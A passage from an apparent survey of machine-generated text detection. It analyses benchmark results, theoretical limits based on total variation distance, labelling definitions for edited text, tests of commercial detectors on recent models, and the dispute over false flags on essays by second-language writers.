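The two ready-made detectors did worst on GPT-4 and claude-instant, as predicted, but the RoBERTa trained on ArguGPT did worst on the two small open models. The English teachers in the same study also recognised essays by stronger models more often than essays by GPT-2. Which generators are hardest to detect thus depends on the detector. The table suggests that a detector does worse the more a generator's writing differs from the machine text it was trained on. The HC3 detector was trained on machine text only from ChatGPT. RoBERTa was trained on essays by seven GPT models, and GPT-4 seems to write more like those models than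 flan-t5 does.

M4's results fit that explanation better than the one based on generator strength. BLOOMz was the hardest generator for GPTZero, which caught between 0% and 7.6% of its texts depending on the domain, yet BLOOMz is not stronger than ChatGPT. GPTZero caught 54% of bloomz-7b's essays in ArguGPT, but that model is much smaller than M4's 176-billion-parameter BLOOMz. Wang and colleagues also conclude that davinci-003, released in the same month as ChatGPT, is harder to detect than ChatGPT. That holds on average, but GPTZero caught 96.2% of davinci-003's peer reviews and only 70.8% of ChatGPT's.

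He and colleagues' explanation for the results of OpenAI's detector, that better text escapes it, has a similar problem. It fits the detector's F1 on Claude's texts, which was below 0.03 in every dataset. But on ChatGPT's texts the detector scored 0.093 for stories and 0.954 for news, and the generator's quality can't account for that gap because ChatGPT wrote both. The classifier that He and colleagues trained on the suite scored at least 0.970 on Claude's texts and had its lowest score, 0.950, on stories by Dolly, one of the weakest generators.

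Detectors have improved along with generators, and *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* measures the two improvements separately. It compares three generations of language models, using each both to write texts and to judge them. The models' average accuracy as detectors rose from 52.0% in the first generation to 93.7% in the third. ArguGPT's finding that gpt-3.5-turbo performed at chance as a detector therefore applies to early chatbots.

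Texts by the newest generators were somewhat harder to detect. Second-generation detectors were about 62% accurate on texts by older generators and about 58% accurate on texts by the newest. This four-point drop is about a tenth of the gain from replacing a first-generation detector with a third-generation one.

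## What a detection score can estimate

A benchmark score depends on both the texts and the detector. On MGTBench's ChatGPT essays, DetectGPT had an F1 of 0.227, while the classifier that He and colleagues trained had an F1 of at least 0.950 on the same essays. DetectGPT's low score therefore can't mean that human and machine essays are hard to tell apart. Statistical theory can describe the texts separately from any real detector by working out how well the best possible detector could do on them.

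### The distance between two kinds of text

Take any property that a text either has or lacks, such as containing the phrase "can lead to". Suppose that 70% of machine essays and 40% of human essays have it, which is a gap of 0.30. The total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text is the largest gap that any property gives, however odd the property. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, gives two equivalent definitions, which for texts come to

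TV = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P(x) is the probability that a machine writes the text x, Q(x) is the probability that a person writes it, A is any set of texts, and the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if machines are as likely as people to write each text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

A detector with a cut-off divides all texts into flagged and unflagged ones, so being flagged is itself a property. The gap for that property is recall minus the false positive rate, and it can't exceed TV. At a false positive rate of f, recall is therefore at most f + TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this to limit AUROC, which is the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false positive rate. The highest possible curve climbs from TV at f = 0 to 1 at f = 1 − TV, then stays flat. The area under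 it is

TV · (1 − TV) + ½ · (1 − TV)² + TV = ½ + TV − TV²/2

and no detector's AUROC can be higher. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the matching limit for accuracy on a balanced test, which is ½ · (1 + TV).

| TV | Highest AUROC | Highest accuracy | Highest recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.595 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
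| 0.86 | 0.990 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 0.98 | 0.9998 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Rearranging the formula gives a lower limit on TV of 1 − √(2 · (1 − AUROC)), so an AUROC of 0.99 means that TV is at least 0.86, apart from sampling error. A low AUROC gives no upper limit on TV, because the detector may be poor.

In M4's arXiv texts, every human abstract contains a double space left over from the source files, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy found one in only 2.2% of the machine abstracts. This difference alone puts the total variation distance (TV) between the two collections at 0.978 or more, without considering the words. A near-perfect detection score on these abstracts therefore shows that the collections are far apart, but not that the writing separates them.

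Removing the double spaces would not necessarily lower the score. XLM-R's type of tokenizer drops repeated spaces, yet XLM-R was still about 99% accurate at telling human abstracts from ChatGPT ones. This implies that the total variation distance (TV) between the two classes is at least about 0.98 without the spacing. TV can't exceed 1, so two differences that each nearly separate the classes give about the same score as one.

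### A distance from which human writers?

The bound compares two fixed distributions, but Schnell argues that no single distribution of human writing exists. Texts by a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language don't come from the same distribution. A benchmark score therefore reflects the distance between the writing of one sample of people and the output of one set of generators and prompts.

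Garland applies this to a university. If one student's essays are within a TV of 0.05 of machine essays, the share of them that a detector flags can be at most 5 percentage points below the share of machine essays it flags. If the university wants a false positive rate of at most 1% for every student, the detector can therefore catch at most 0.01 + 0.05 = 6% of machine essays. In another example, 10% of students write that close to machine text, so a detector with 80% recall must wrongly flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5% of all honest essays.

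Garland concludes that better engineering can't remove this trade-off. That is true wherever such students exist, but Garland's figures are illustrations, and Garland describes the real ones as unknown. The same inequality gives an upper bound on the share of such writers in a benchmark. ArguGPT's RoBERTa made at most five errors on 700 test essays, half of them written by people, so its false positive rate there was at most about 1.4%. Ignoring sampling error, this means that at most about 1.5% of the human essays' writers could have been within 0.05 of the machine essays. The overlap therefore seems to be small for these writers and models, but the figure can't be carried over to other writers or to a generator told to imitate a learner.

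### More text for each decision

Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as models improve, which would lower the ceiling for every detector. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector needn't decide from a single text. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect many of its posts. If the n posts are independent and all come from the same source, the distance between n machine posts and n human posts is

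TVₙ = 1 − exp(−n · I + o(n))

I is the Chernoff information, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is above zero unless they are identical. The term o(n) grows more slowly than n, so TVₙ approaches 1 exponentially as the number of posts increases.

Suppose that 60% of a machine's posts and 40% of a person's have some property, and that the posts don't differ in any other way. For one post, TV is 0.2 and AUROC can't exceed 0.68. With 25 posts from one account, the best rule is to call the account a machine if at least 13 of them have the property. This rule is right about 85% of the time, so TV is 0.69 and AUROC can't exceed about 0.95.

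Chakraborty and colleagues also estimate how many texts a detector needs to reach a given AUROC when the distance for one text is δ. The number grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) · log(1 / (1 − AUROC))

so halving δ quadruples it. They present this as a requirement for any two distributions, but it is really the worst case. If 10% of a machine's posts contain something that people never write, δ is 0.1, and 30 posts are enough to catch the machine about 96% of the time with no false alarms. In their own experiment, a simple word-based classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two texts from the same source instead of one.

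The results of Sadasivan and colleagues and Chakraborty and colleagues are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a single decision on a fixed amount of text, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe what happens as the amount of text grows. Their result helps a moderator with hundreds of posts much more than a teacher with one essay. The sentences of an essay also depend on one another, and Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem requires more text when that dependence is stronger.

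A teacher needs to know how long one text must be. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, answer this for detectors that average a score over tokens. If the average is μ for people and μ′ for machines, with standard deviations σ and σ′ per token, the detector needs at least

n = (1/ρ) · ((z·σ + z′·σ′) / (μ′ − μ))²

tokens. The values z and z′ depend on the chosen false positive rate and recall, and ρ is a discount, between 0 and 1, for dependence between tokens. A smaller gap between the averages is costly, since half the gap means four times the text.

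They then tested detectors on Wikipedia articles, news and product reviews, with machine texts generated by two small open models. At a false positive rate of 5%, Binoculars had a recall of 10.5% on passages of 10 tokens and 59.1% on passages of 200. Log-Likelihood reached 36.3% at 200 tokens. Extrapolating from the formula suggests that it would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80%, but they tested nothing longer than 200.

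The share of human texts a fixed cut-off flags also depends on passage length. Janga and Zhan set cut-offs that flagged 5% of human texts at 200 tokens, then applied them to 10-token passages. Binoculars flagged 29.4% of the human passages and Log-Likelihood flagged 1.0%. Short passages give noisier averages, which puts more human texts past the cut-off. But Log-Likelihood's average for human text also falls sharply in short passages, which has the opposite effect.

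### Difficulty and ability

The bound describes the texts given a perfect detector, but benchmarks test imperfect ones. Exam boards have a similar problem, because a mark of 60% may come from a weak candidate on an easy paper or a strong one on a hard paper. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. In one widely used version, the chance of a correct answer is

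P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · (θ − β)))

where θ is the candidate's ability, β is the question's difficulty and α is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. With α = 2, a candidate of ability 1 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 2.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, treated texts as exam questions and detectors as the candidates. They took 16,000 human texts, split equally among research abstracts, Reddit stories, news and Yelp reviews. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote 4,000 texts, given the first 30 words of a human text for each. These models are newer than any generator in the three suites but are no longer the latest. Fourteen detectors judged all 32,000 texts. Eleven were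 likelihood-based, and three were ready-made RoBERTa classifiers, including the HC3 detector. None of the detectors had been trained on these texts.

Their model uses the formula above, except that θ, α and β are each a list of five numbers, so a detector can have five different abilities. They chose five after comparing models with 2 to 15 abilities on held-out answers. Every detector has its largest value on the same ability.

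The table shows six of the detectors. The last column is the share of all texts that each detector flagged, calculated from its F1 and accuracy.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 | Accuracy | Main ability | Texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.742 | 0.626 | 0.625 | 0.49 | 50% |
| Log-Likelihood | 0.642 | 0.672 | 0.627 | 1.70 | 64% |
| Log-Rank | 0.621 | 0.703 | 0.656 | 1.58 | 66% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.600 | 0.686 | 0.608 | 2.00 | 75% |
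| HC3 detector | 0.507 | 0.637 | 0.522 | 0.92 | 82% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.421 | 0.665 | 0.505 | 1.23 | 98% |

DetectGPT has the best AUROC of all 14 detectors and the worst F1. The ranking also changes with the kind of text. The Rank detector has the best AUROC on research abstracts (0.876) but is close to guessing on Yelp reviews (0.511). A single ranking therefore reflects the mixture of texts as much as the detectors, as the 2025 contest also showed.

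The best AUROC of 0.742 implies, by the bound, only that TV is at least 0.28. A classifier trained on the texts might have done far better, so the low score doesn't show that these generators write almost like people.

A detector's main ability probably reflects how readily it labels text as machine-generated, as well as its skill. RoBERTa-Large, which flags almost everything and is right half the time, has a higher main ability than DetectGPT, which is right 62.5% of the time. Across the 14 detectors, this ability has a rank correlation of 0.87 with F1, which favors detectors that flag freely. The estimates of each text's difficulty also rest on very little data. The model estimates ten numbers for every text from 14 right or wrong answers, so much of the result must come from the model's starting assumptions.

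### Cut-offs chosen on the test itself

Item response theory requires right and wrong answers, so Zhao and colleagues turned scores into labels. For each detector, they chose the cut-off with the largest difference between recall and false positive rate on the same 32,000 texts. On a balanced test, that is also the most accurate cut-off, so the accuracies above are the highest any single cut-off could give. A cut-off chosen without labelled texts of the same kind would probably be less accurate. Even with the best cut-off, Log-Rank, the most accurate detector, wrongly flagged about half of the human texts.

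This way of choosing also explains why RoBERTa-Large has the highest F1 scores of any detector on news and reviews, 0.666 and 0.669, despite an AUROC below 0.5. An AUROC that low means it tends to rank human texts above machine ones, so the best it can do is to flag nearly everything. A program that flagged every text would get the same F1 scores.

The HC3 detector's results show how much scores depend on the cut-off. Its F1 is 0.637 overall but 0.046, 0.248, 0.336 and 0.447 in the four domains. With one cut-off, an overall F1 can't be higher than the best of its parts, so the overall and domain scores must come from different cut-offs, although the paper describes only one procedure. The abilities and difficulties depend on the same labels, and Zhao and colleagues list this as a limitation.

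Zhao and colleagues also used the model to shrink the benchmark. They sorted the texts into 12 groups with similar estimated difficulty and sharpness and kept the 174 nearest the centre of each group, which gave 2,088 texts, or 6.5% of the total. The detectors' accuracies followed much the same pattern on this subset, though several were higher than on the full set. A random sample of that size would also estimate each accuracy to within about two percentage points, so using the model to choose the texts may have added little. They also don't know whether the subset would work for a detector outside the 14.

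Item response theory could in principle put ArguGPT, MGTBench and M4 on one scale if the same detectors had classified texts from all three. Only GPTZero did, and its developer changed it between the tests.

### What counts as machine-generated

All of these methods take the label on each text as given. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) collects conflicting definitions of machine-generated text. Crothers and colleagues (2023) count any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine". Wu and colleagues (2025) count only cohesive, grammatical and relevant text that a language model generated. Under the first definition, a student's essay counts as machine-generated if ChatGPT corrected its commas. Under the second, the most repetitive Wikipedia articles that BLOOMz generated for M4 might not count.

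The definition of machine-generated text can change what a detection score means. Schnell recounts an experiment from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 TOEFL essays. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged 11.6%. The experimenters reported both figures as false positive rates, which assumes that the essays still count as human-written after the change. By Crothers and colleagues' definition, the enriched essays would count as machine-generated, and 11.6% would be a very low recall.

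Schnell writes a label as Y = g(Z), where Z is the full history of how someone produced a text and g is the rule that reduces that history to "human" or "machine". The detector's only input is the finished text. It can predict Y very accurately even if g has little to do with what a teacher or editor wants to know.

In ArguGPT, MGTBench and M4, the rule is simple because most of the texts were written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. People presumably wrote the human texts without a language model, and models wrote the machine texts from a question, title or headline. ArguGPT's GPT-2 essays are a partial exception because they continue a person's opening sentences. The benchmarks leave out student essays polished by a model, model drafts rewritten by a student, and essays that a student wrote from a model's outline. M4 gained mixed texts only when M4GT-Bench added the task of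 finding where the author changes.

Later papers differ on how to classify human writing that a model has polished. MGTBench 2.0 labels it as machine text. *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a detector for scientific papers, gives polished text its own class, but its public demo merges that class with human writing. In its test on peer reviews, the detector classified 90% to 100% of the model-written reviews as AI-generated, but at most 3% of the polished ones. Under MGTBench 2.0's labels, nearly all of those polished reviews would count as misses.

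### Edited text is not halfway between the two

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) tested whether polished text looks like a weaker form of machine text, partly using M4's material. They took human texts from four of M4's domains, added Reddit stories, and had eight open models write new texts, using M4's prompts where they could. Three of the models also edited 1,000 of the human texts, following 31 instructions that ranged from fixing the grammar to adding detail. This gave 273,420 edited texts for the analysis.

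They trained a logistic regression on 14 features of style. They also ran EditLens, a detector built to measure how much a model has edited a text. The table gives AUROC for each pair of classes, using the larger of the two EditLens versions.

| Pair | 14 style features | EditLens |
|---|---|---|
| Human and generated | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Edited and generated | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Human and edited | 0.80 | 0.97 |

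Generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than human ones and spread their words more evenly. Editing raised variety only slightly and made the spread less even. Its strongest effect was to lower the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, a feature that hardly helps to identify generated text. By these features, edited texts are much closer to their human originals than to generated texts, so a style-based detector trained on M4's human and generated texts would probably label most edited texts human.

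EditLens shows that this resemblance is only partial. By the bound, its AUROC of 0.97 means that human and edited texts are at least 0.75 apart. With the style features, edited and generated texts are at least 0.80 apart. All three kinds of text are therefore far from one another, so a detector could learn to group edited text with either human or generated text, and no score can show which grouping is right.

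A three-way label still hides differences in degree. *MixDetect* (2026) multiplies how much of a text a model edited by how heavily it edited those parts, so a light edit throughout and a heavy edit of one paragraph can give the same product.

Mixed authorship also weakens the theoretical guarantee that longer texts are easier to judge. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the total variation argument to machine texts in which a share α is human-like. In its proof, the exponent that drives the errors towards zero is multiplied by (1 − α)². If half of a text is human-like, the same guarantee requires four times as much text.

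### The rule that the user wants to enforce

Even a perfect record of which words came from a model might not settle whether a writer broke a journal's or university's rules. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) compares the 2026 rules of three machine-learning conferences. Authors who use a model to edit their language needn't mention it at NeurIPS but must declare it at ICLR. ICML has two sets of rules for reviewers. One bans language models, and the other allows their use for understanding and polishing but not for judgement.

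They give the example of a reviewer who writes a full assessment and asks a model to correct the English, which most venues allow. Another reviewer breaks the rules by pasting a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot, but writes every word of the review. A detector would rate the first review as more likely to be machine-written.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose that benchmark builders publish recipes instead of fixed sets of texts. A recipe starts with a person's draft or notes and specifies the human and machine steps that follow and the policy for labeling the result. When the policy changes, the builder relabels the same texts. But a review can read the same whether a model corrected it, expanded it from the reviewer's notes or wrote it alone. Telling these cases apart may require drafts, edit histories or tool logs, which ArguGPT, MGTBench and M4 don't include.

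## Tests of detectors in use on current models

Developers have since replaced many of the detectors in the 2023 benchmarks, and few people still use the generators. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested the detectors that schools and publishers now buy, using text from much newer models. The best of these products do far better on plainly prompted text than M4's results suggested, but accuracy varies widely between products, and their false positive rates are harder to determine.

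### Three commercial detectors in 2025

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram's May 2025 release, version 2 of GPTZero's API, OriginalityAI's "Turbo" model and the open RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI trained on GPT-2's output. They used 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 Amazon reviews, 200 blog posts, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage from a prompt giving a topic and target length.

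The table gives the errors when every detector flags texts that score 0.5 or more. The last four columns show the share of each generator's texts that the detector missed.

| Detector | Human texts flagged | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
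| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

GPTZero caught only 11 of claude-instant's 100 essays in ArguGPT, but here it missed at most 3% of the texts by two later Claude models. Half of the passages are novel excerpts, and the human-written ones average 967 words, so these overall rates mostly describe long fiction. Passages under 50 words were harder to detect. GPTZero missed between 1% and 13% of the very short Amazon reviews, depending on the generator. Its highest miss rate, 44% on Claude Opus 4's short news passages, comes from only nine texts.

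OriginalityAI ranked the texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.984 for every genre and generator, but it still missed over a third of Claude Opus 4's texts because its cut-off was in the wrong place. When Jabarian and Imas used the best cut-off for each genre, it missed 0.2% of that model's novel excerpts, but they chose those cut-offs on the test texts. The best cut-off for Pangram ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.000 for novels, and a buyer cannot know these values in advance.

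Jabarian and Imas also propose that an institution set a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will accept, and compare detectors at that rate. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.4% of any generator's texts, OriginalityAI missed between 0.8% and 23%, and GPTZero missed every text. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed at most 2.9%.

That jump comes from only about five human passages. GPTZero's scores cluster at the two ends of the scale, and it flagged the same 0.7% of human passages, about 14, whether the cut-off was 0.1 or 0.9. A cap of 0.5% allows nine. No cut-off could spare enough of the 14 without also missing the machine texts, so the only cut-off that met the cap flagged nothing. Pangram's claim to be the only tool that passes the strict test therefore depends, in the comparison with GPTZero, on the same few passages.

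OpenAI's old detector failed in opposite ways in two studies. In MGTBench its F1 score on Claude's texts was below 0.03, so it flagged almost none of them, while Jabarian and Imas found that it flagged nearly all texts, both human and machine-written. The detector's two outputs may have been swapped in one of the studies. If "human" and "machine" are exchanged in Jabarian and Imas's figures, the detector flags 5% of human texts and less than 1% of Claude's, which is close to the MGTBench result. Its AUROC, between 0.40 and 0.78, would be poor either way.

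### GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries

Epoch AI, a research group, tested newer versions of the same three products in June 2026: Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero's model of 11 May 2026 and Originality.ai's Turbo 3.0.2. The 495 human passages, each about 500 words, came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists who published them before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine passages. These three models are no longer the latest, but they are the newest in any of these studies.

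Each model wrote from two kinds of prompt. One was a short general request, such as for a story about a lost dog. The other included five passages by a real author and asked for something new in the same style. Epoch AI used each detector's default verdict and counted only an unqualified "AI" verdict as a detection.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Missed, short prompt | Missed, style imitation | Missed, imitation of scientists |
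|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 | 29 of 99 |

Generators improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026, and text written from a plain prompt became easier for these products to catch. In M4, GPTZero missed three quarters of ChatGPT's research abstracts. In this test, it missed one of 99 scientific passages that the models wrote from a short prompt. Scientific writing is still the products' main weakness when the model imitates an author. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini did so.

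Of the 19 human-written texts that Originality.ai wrongly flagged, 16 were fiction. A year earlier, the company's detector had flagged almost no human text but missed many machine-written novel excerpts. The company may have changed its cut-off between the two tests, though they also used different fiction.

Zero false flags in 495 passages is a good result, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the passages were independent, it would probably be below 0.8%. Each author wrote five of them, though, and if a detector tended to treat all five alike, the upper bound would be closer to 4%. All 99 authors are established writers, so the test does not measure how often schoolchildren or people writing in a second language would be falsely flagged.

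### When the verdict is "mixed"

Epoch AI's texts were entirely human or entirely machine-written, but Pangram and GPTZero can also label a document "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both products on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both had very low false positive rates for the plain "AI" label. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the count also included "mixed" verdicts and those GPTZero marked as less certain, and Pangram's rose sharply when the count included "mixed" verdicts. An admissions office that treats "mixed" as evidence of cheating can't rely on the error rate that the company advertises for the "AI" label.

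Detectors are hard to test on text from after 2022 because nobody can be sure that a person wrote it unaided. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on original academic texts from 2023 to 2025, with a cut-off of 0.50. Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%, with much higher rates outside science and engineering. The researchers call these flag rates, not false positive rates, because some of the writers may have used AI. Testers can avoid this problem by using older human texts, but then they can't tell how the detectors treat people who have since picked up chatbot phrases.

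### Five detectors on security papers

The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) describes a test that Layton, Traynor and colleagues prepared for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They collected about 6,000 papers submitted to leading computer security conferences before ChatGPT's release and had language models write a version of each. They then ran the five most popular commercial detectors on both sets. False positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and miss rates from 0.3% to 99.6%.

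Two of the five detectors did well. Small changes to the way the models wrote the papers made the detectors far less reliable. The university didn't name the detectors or generators in its announcement, or give the detectors' versions or cut-offs, so readers can't tell whether these two also did well in the other tests.

Traynor concludes that these tools can't be used to decide cases in which careers are at stake. Jabarian and Imas's results seem to point the other way, but detectors vary enough for both conclusions to hold. One has a false positive rate of 0.05% and another 68.6%. This variation weakens any general claim that "AI detectors" are accurate, as well as claims that some percentage of published papers is machine-written.

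### Open detectors and unseen generators

Researchers mostly build on open detectors, and not everyone can pay for a commercial one. In a March 2026 benchmark, Baidya and colleagues tested detectors trained on HC3 or on their Mistral corpus against text from five open models absent from training. These ranged from TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They conclude that no detector copes reliably with new generators and new domains at once. Although the detectors had not seen these five models in training, all five are small and several are old, so they don't represent current models.

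Their results for detectors trained on HC3 and tested on the Mistral corpus are informative about new generators too, because 69% of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum as Mistral's. Three detectors that were nearly perfect on HC3 failed in two different ways:

| Detector trained on HC3 | AUROC on HC3 | AUROC on Mistral corpus | Accuracy on HC3 | Accuracy on Mistral corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
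| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 96.8% | 79.7% |
| Small convolutional network | 1.000 | 0.830 | 99.2% | 71.2% |
| Classifier with over 60 style features | 1.000 | 0.863 | 99.3% | 72.5% |

The average scores suggest that the last two detectors missed a little under half of Mistral's answers, a failure one would expect with a new generator. RoBERTa caught nearly all of them but flagged about 41% of the human answers, compared with about 6% on HC3. Mistral can't have caused these false positives, because it didn't write the human answers. Baidya and colleagues took the two sets of Reddit answers from different published collections, so a difference in formatting may be one cause.

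The 2023 benchmarks predicted this part of the results well. In M4, a RoBERTa detector trained on one source also did almost perfectly on that source and unpredictably on others. Broader training data presumably explains much of the commercial detectors' lead, although the companies don't publish enough detail to confirm it.

### RAID and the fixed false positive rate

Detectors are hard to compare across studies when each study uses its own texts and cut-offs. Dugan and colleagues built the RAID benchmark so that detectors could be compared on the same texts. It covers 11 generators, eight domains, four settings for how a generator picks its words and 11 ways of altering the generated text. In 2024, they tested eight open and four commercial detectors on it and found them easy to fool.

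RAID also has a public leaderboard. Developers run their detectors on the test texts and submit the scores, and a program evaluates every submission in the same way. It sets each detector's cut-off to give a fixed false positive rate, so a detector can't rank higher by flagging more human-written texts.

A contest in early 2025 scored detectors at a fixed false positive rate of 5%. According to *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), nine teams submitted 23 detectors. The two best, from Pangram and Leidos, caught 99.3% of the unaltered machine texts and 97.7% when the test included altered ones. The organisers note that every generator and domain in the test also appears in RAID's training data. The 99.3% score is therefore an in-distribution result on a very large scale, comparable to RoBERTa's on ArguGPT's essays, and gives little idea of how the same detectors would do on later models.

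Companies now cite their RAID results in advertising. GPTZero reports catching 95.7% of RAID's machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and over 99% when discontinued models such as GPT-3.5 are excluded, and calls itself the most accurate commercial detector on that basis. Trinka, which sells software for academic writing, claims first place on RAID's research abstracts, ahead of GPTZero, with an AUROC of 0.999. Both claims can be true, because GPTZero's concerns recall over the whole benchmark and Trinka's concerns ranking within one domain. GPTZero's figures suggest that most of the texts it misses come from old generators, which is consistent with the finding in ArguGPT and M4 that weaker generators aren't always easier to detect.

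AUROC hides differences between detectors that a school would care about. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) tested seven open detectors on seven kinds of writing, three of them in four languages. The generators were GPT-4o and three small open models. Each kind of writing had 500 human texts and 100 from each generator, drawn from sources that the detectors' developers hadn't used. The table sorts the detectors by AUROC.

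| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% | Recall at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.849 | 58% | 67% | 72% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.841 | 49% | 61% | 68% |
| Log-Rank | 0.776 | 9% | 40% | 50% |
| MAGE | 0.684 | 11% | 19% | 29% |
| PHD (intrinsic dimension) | 0.679 | 8% | 23% | 37% |
| RADAR | 0.601 | 5% | 15% | 27% |
| T5Sentinel | 0.518 | 3% | 9% | 14% |

Ranking the detectors by recall at a 1% false positive rate instead of by AUROC changes the order only in the middle, where Log-Rank drops behind MAGE. The gaps between detectors change much more. Log-Rank's AUROC is 0.07 lower than Binoculars', but at a 1% false positive rate it catches less than a sixth as many texts. Tufts and colleagues also found that AUROC tracks recall most closely at false positive rates between 40% and 60%, which are higher than any school would want.

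Their test probably overstates how well the detectors work. The human texts were often much longer than the machine ones (for computer code, an average of 4,497 tokens against 487), and the researchers say this should make the human texts easier to recognise.

A false positive rate fixed on one set of texts may not hold on another. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) set cut-offs on a sample of reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, aiming for 1% false positives. On other ICLR reviews, Binoculars flagged 2.2% of human reviews, 54.2% of GPT reviews and 99.6% of Llama reviews. On reviews from another conference, NeurIPS, the GLTR detector's false positive rate reached 10.6% with the cut-off set for GPT reviews. Both conferences cover the same field, so a university that sets a cut-off on old essays from one department can expect the false positive rate to change at least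 as much in another.

### The dispute over English learners

The best-known criticism of detectors is that they wrongly flag the work of people writing in a second language as machine-generated. The main evidence is the 2023 experiment mentioned earlier, in which Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors, including GPTZero, on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese education forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged over 61% of these essays, but they were nearly always right on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Liang's later account, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025), adds that all seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays and at least one flagged 89. The 18 were significantly more predictable to a language model than the rest.

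ArguGPT's results conflict with those of Liang and colleagues. GPTZero correctly classified as human 98.28% of the human essays in ArguGPT's test set, most of them by learners, and all 500 of the new essays by learners in China. Chance can't explain the difference, because even the best of the seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays as machine-generated.

The essays came from different sources, and the tests may also have used different versions of GPTZero and different cut-offs. The essays people post on a forum may be unusual. Neither group tested the other's essays, so the published results don't show how much each difference contributed. The 61% is also an average over seven products, not a figure for GPTZero alone.

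*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) retested the same 91 essays with the 2025 version of Plagramme, a commercial detector. It flagged 23.1% of them and none of the American essays. That rate is much lower than the earlier 61%, or the best earlier detector's 48%, but still very high. With only 91 essays, the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 33%. The scores were almost unrelated to how predictable the essays were, so Liang and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit this detector.

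The result may overstate how well today's detectors work in general, because the essays have been public since 2023 and a company could have trained its detector on them. Tufts and colleagues list the essays among the texts that RADAR's developers used for training or testing.

Al Ali and colleagues tested Czech essays by learners and native pupils. Plagramme flagged 2 of 100 essays by learners and 1 of 100 by pupils. Among essays by more advanced writers, it flagged none of 29 by learners and 1 of 29 by native speakers. The researchers found no systematic bias, but they had chosen Plagramme after an informal survey because it did well on their test documents, so its low rates are less impressive.

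The Czech essays also suggest why language matters. A limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable, and mistakes make it less predictable. The TOEFL essays were more predictable than the American ones, but the essays by learners of Czech were less predictable than the pupils', perhaps because Czech has many more word endings to get wrong. A detector that flagged predictable text would therefore work against learners of English and in favor of learners of Czech.

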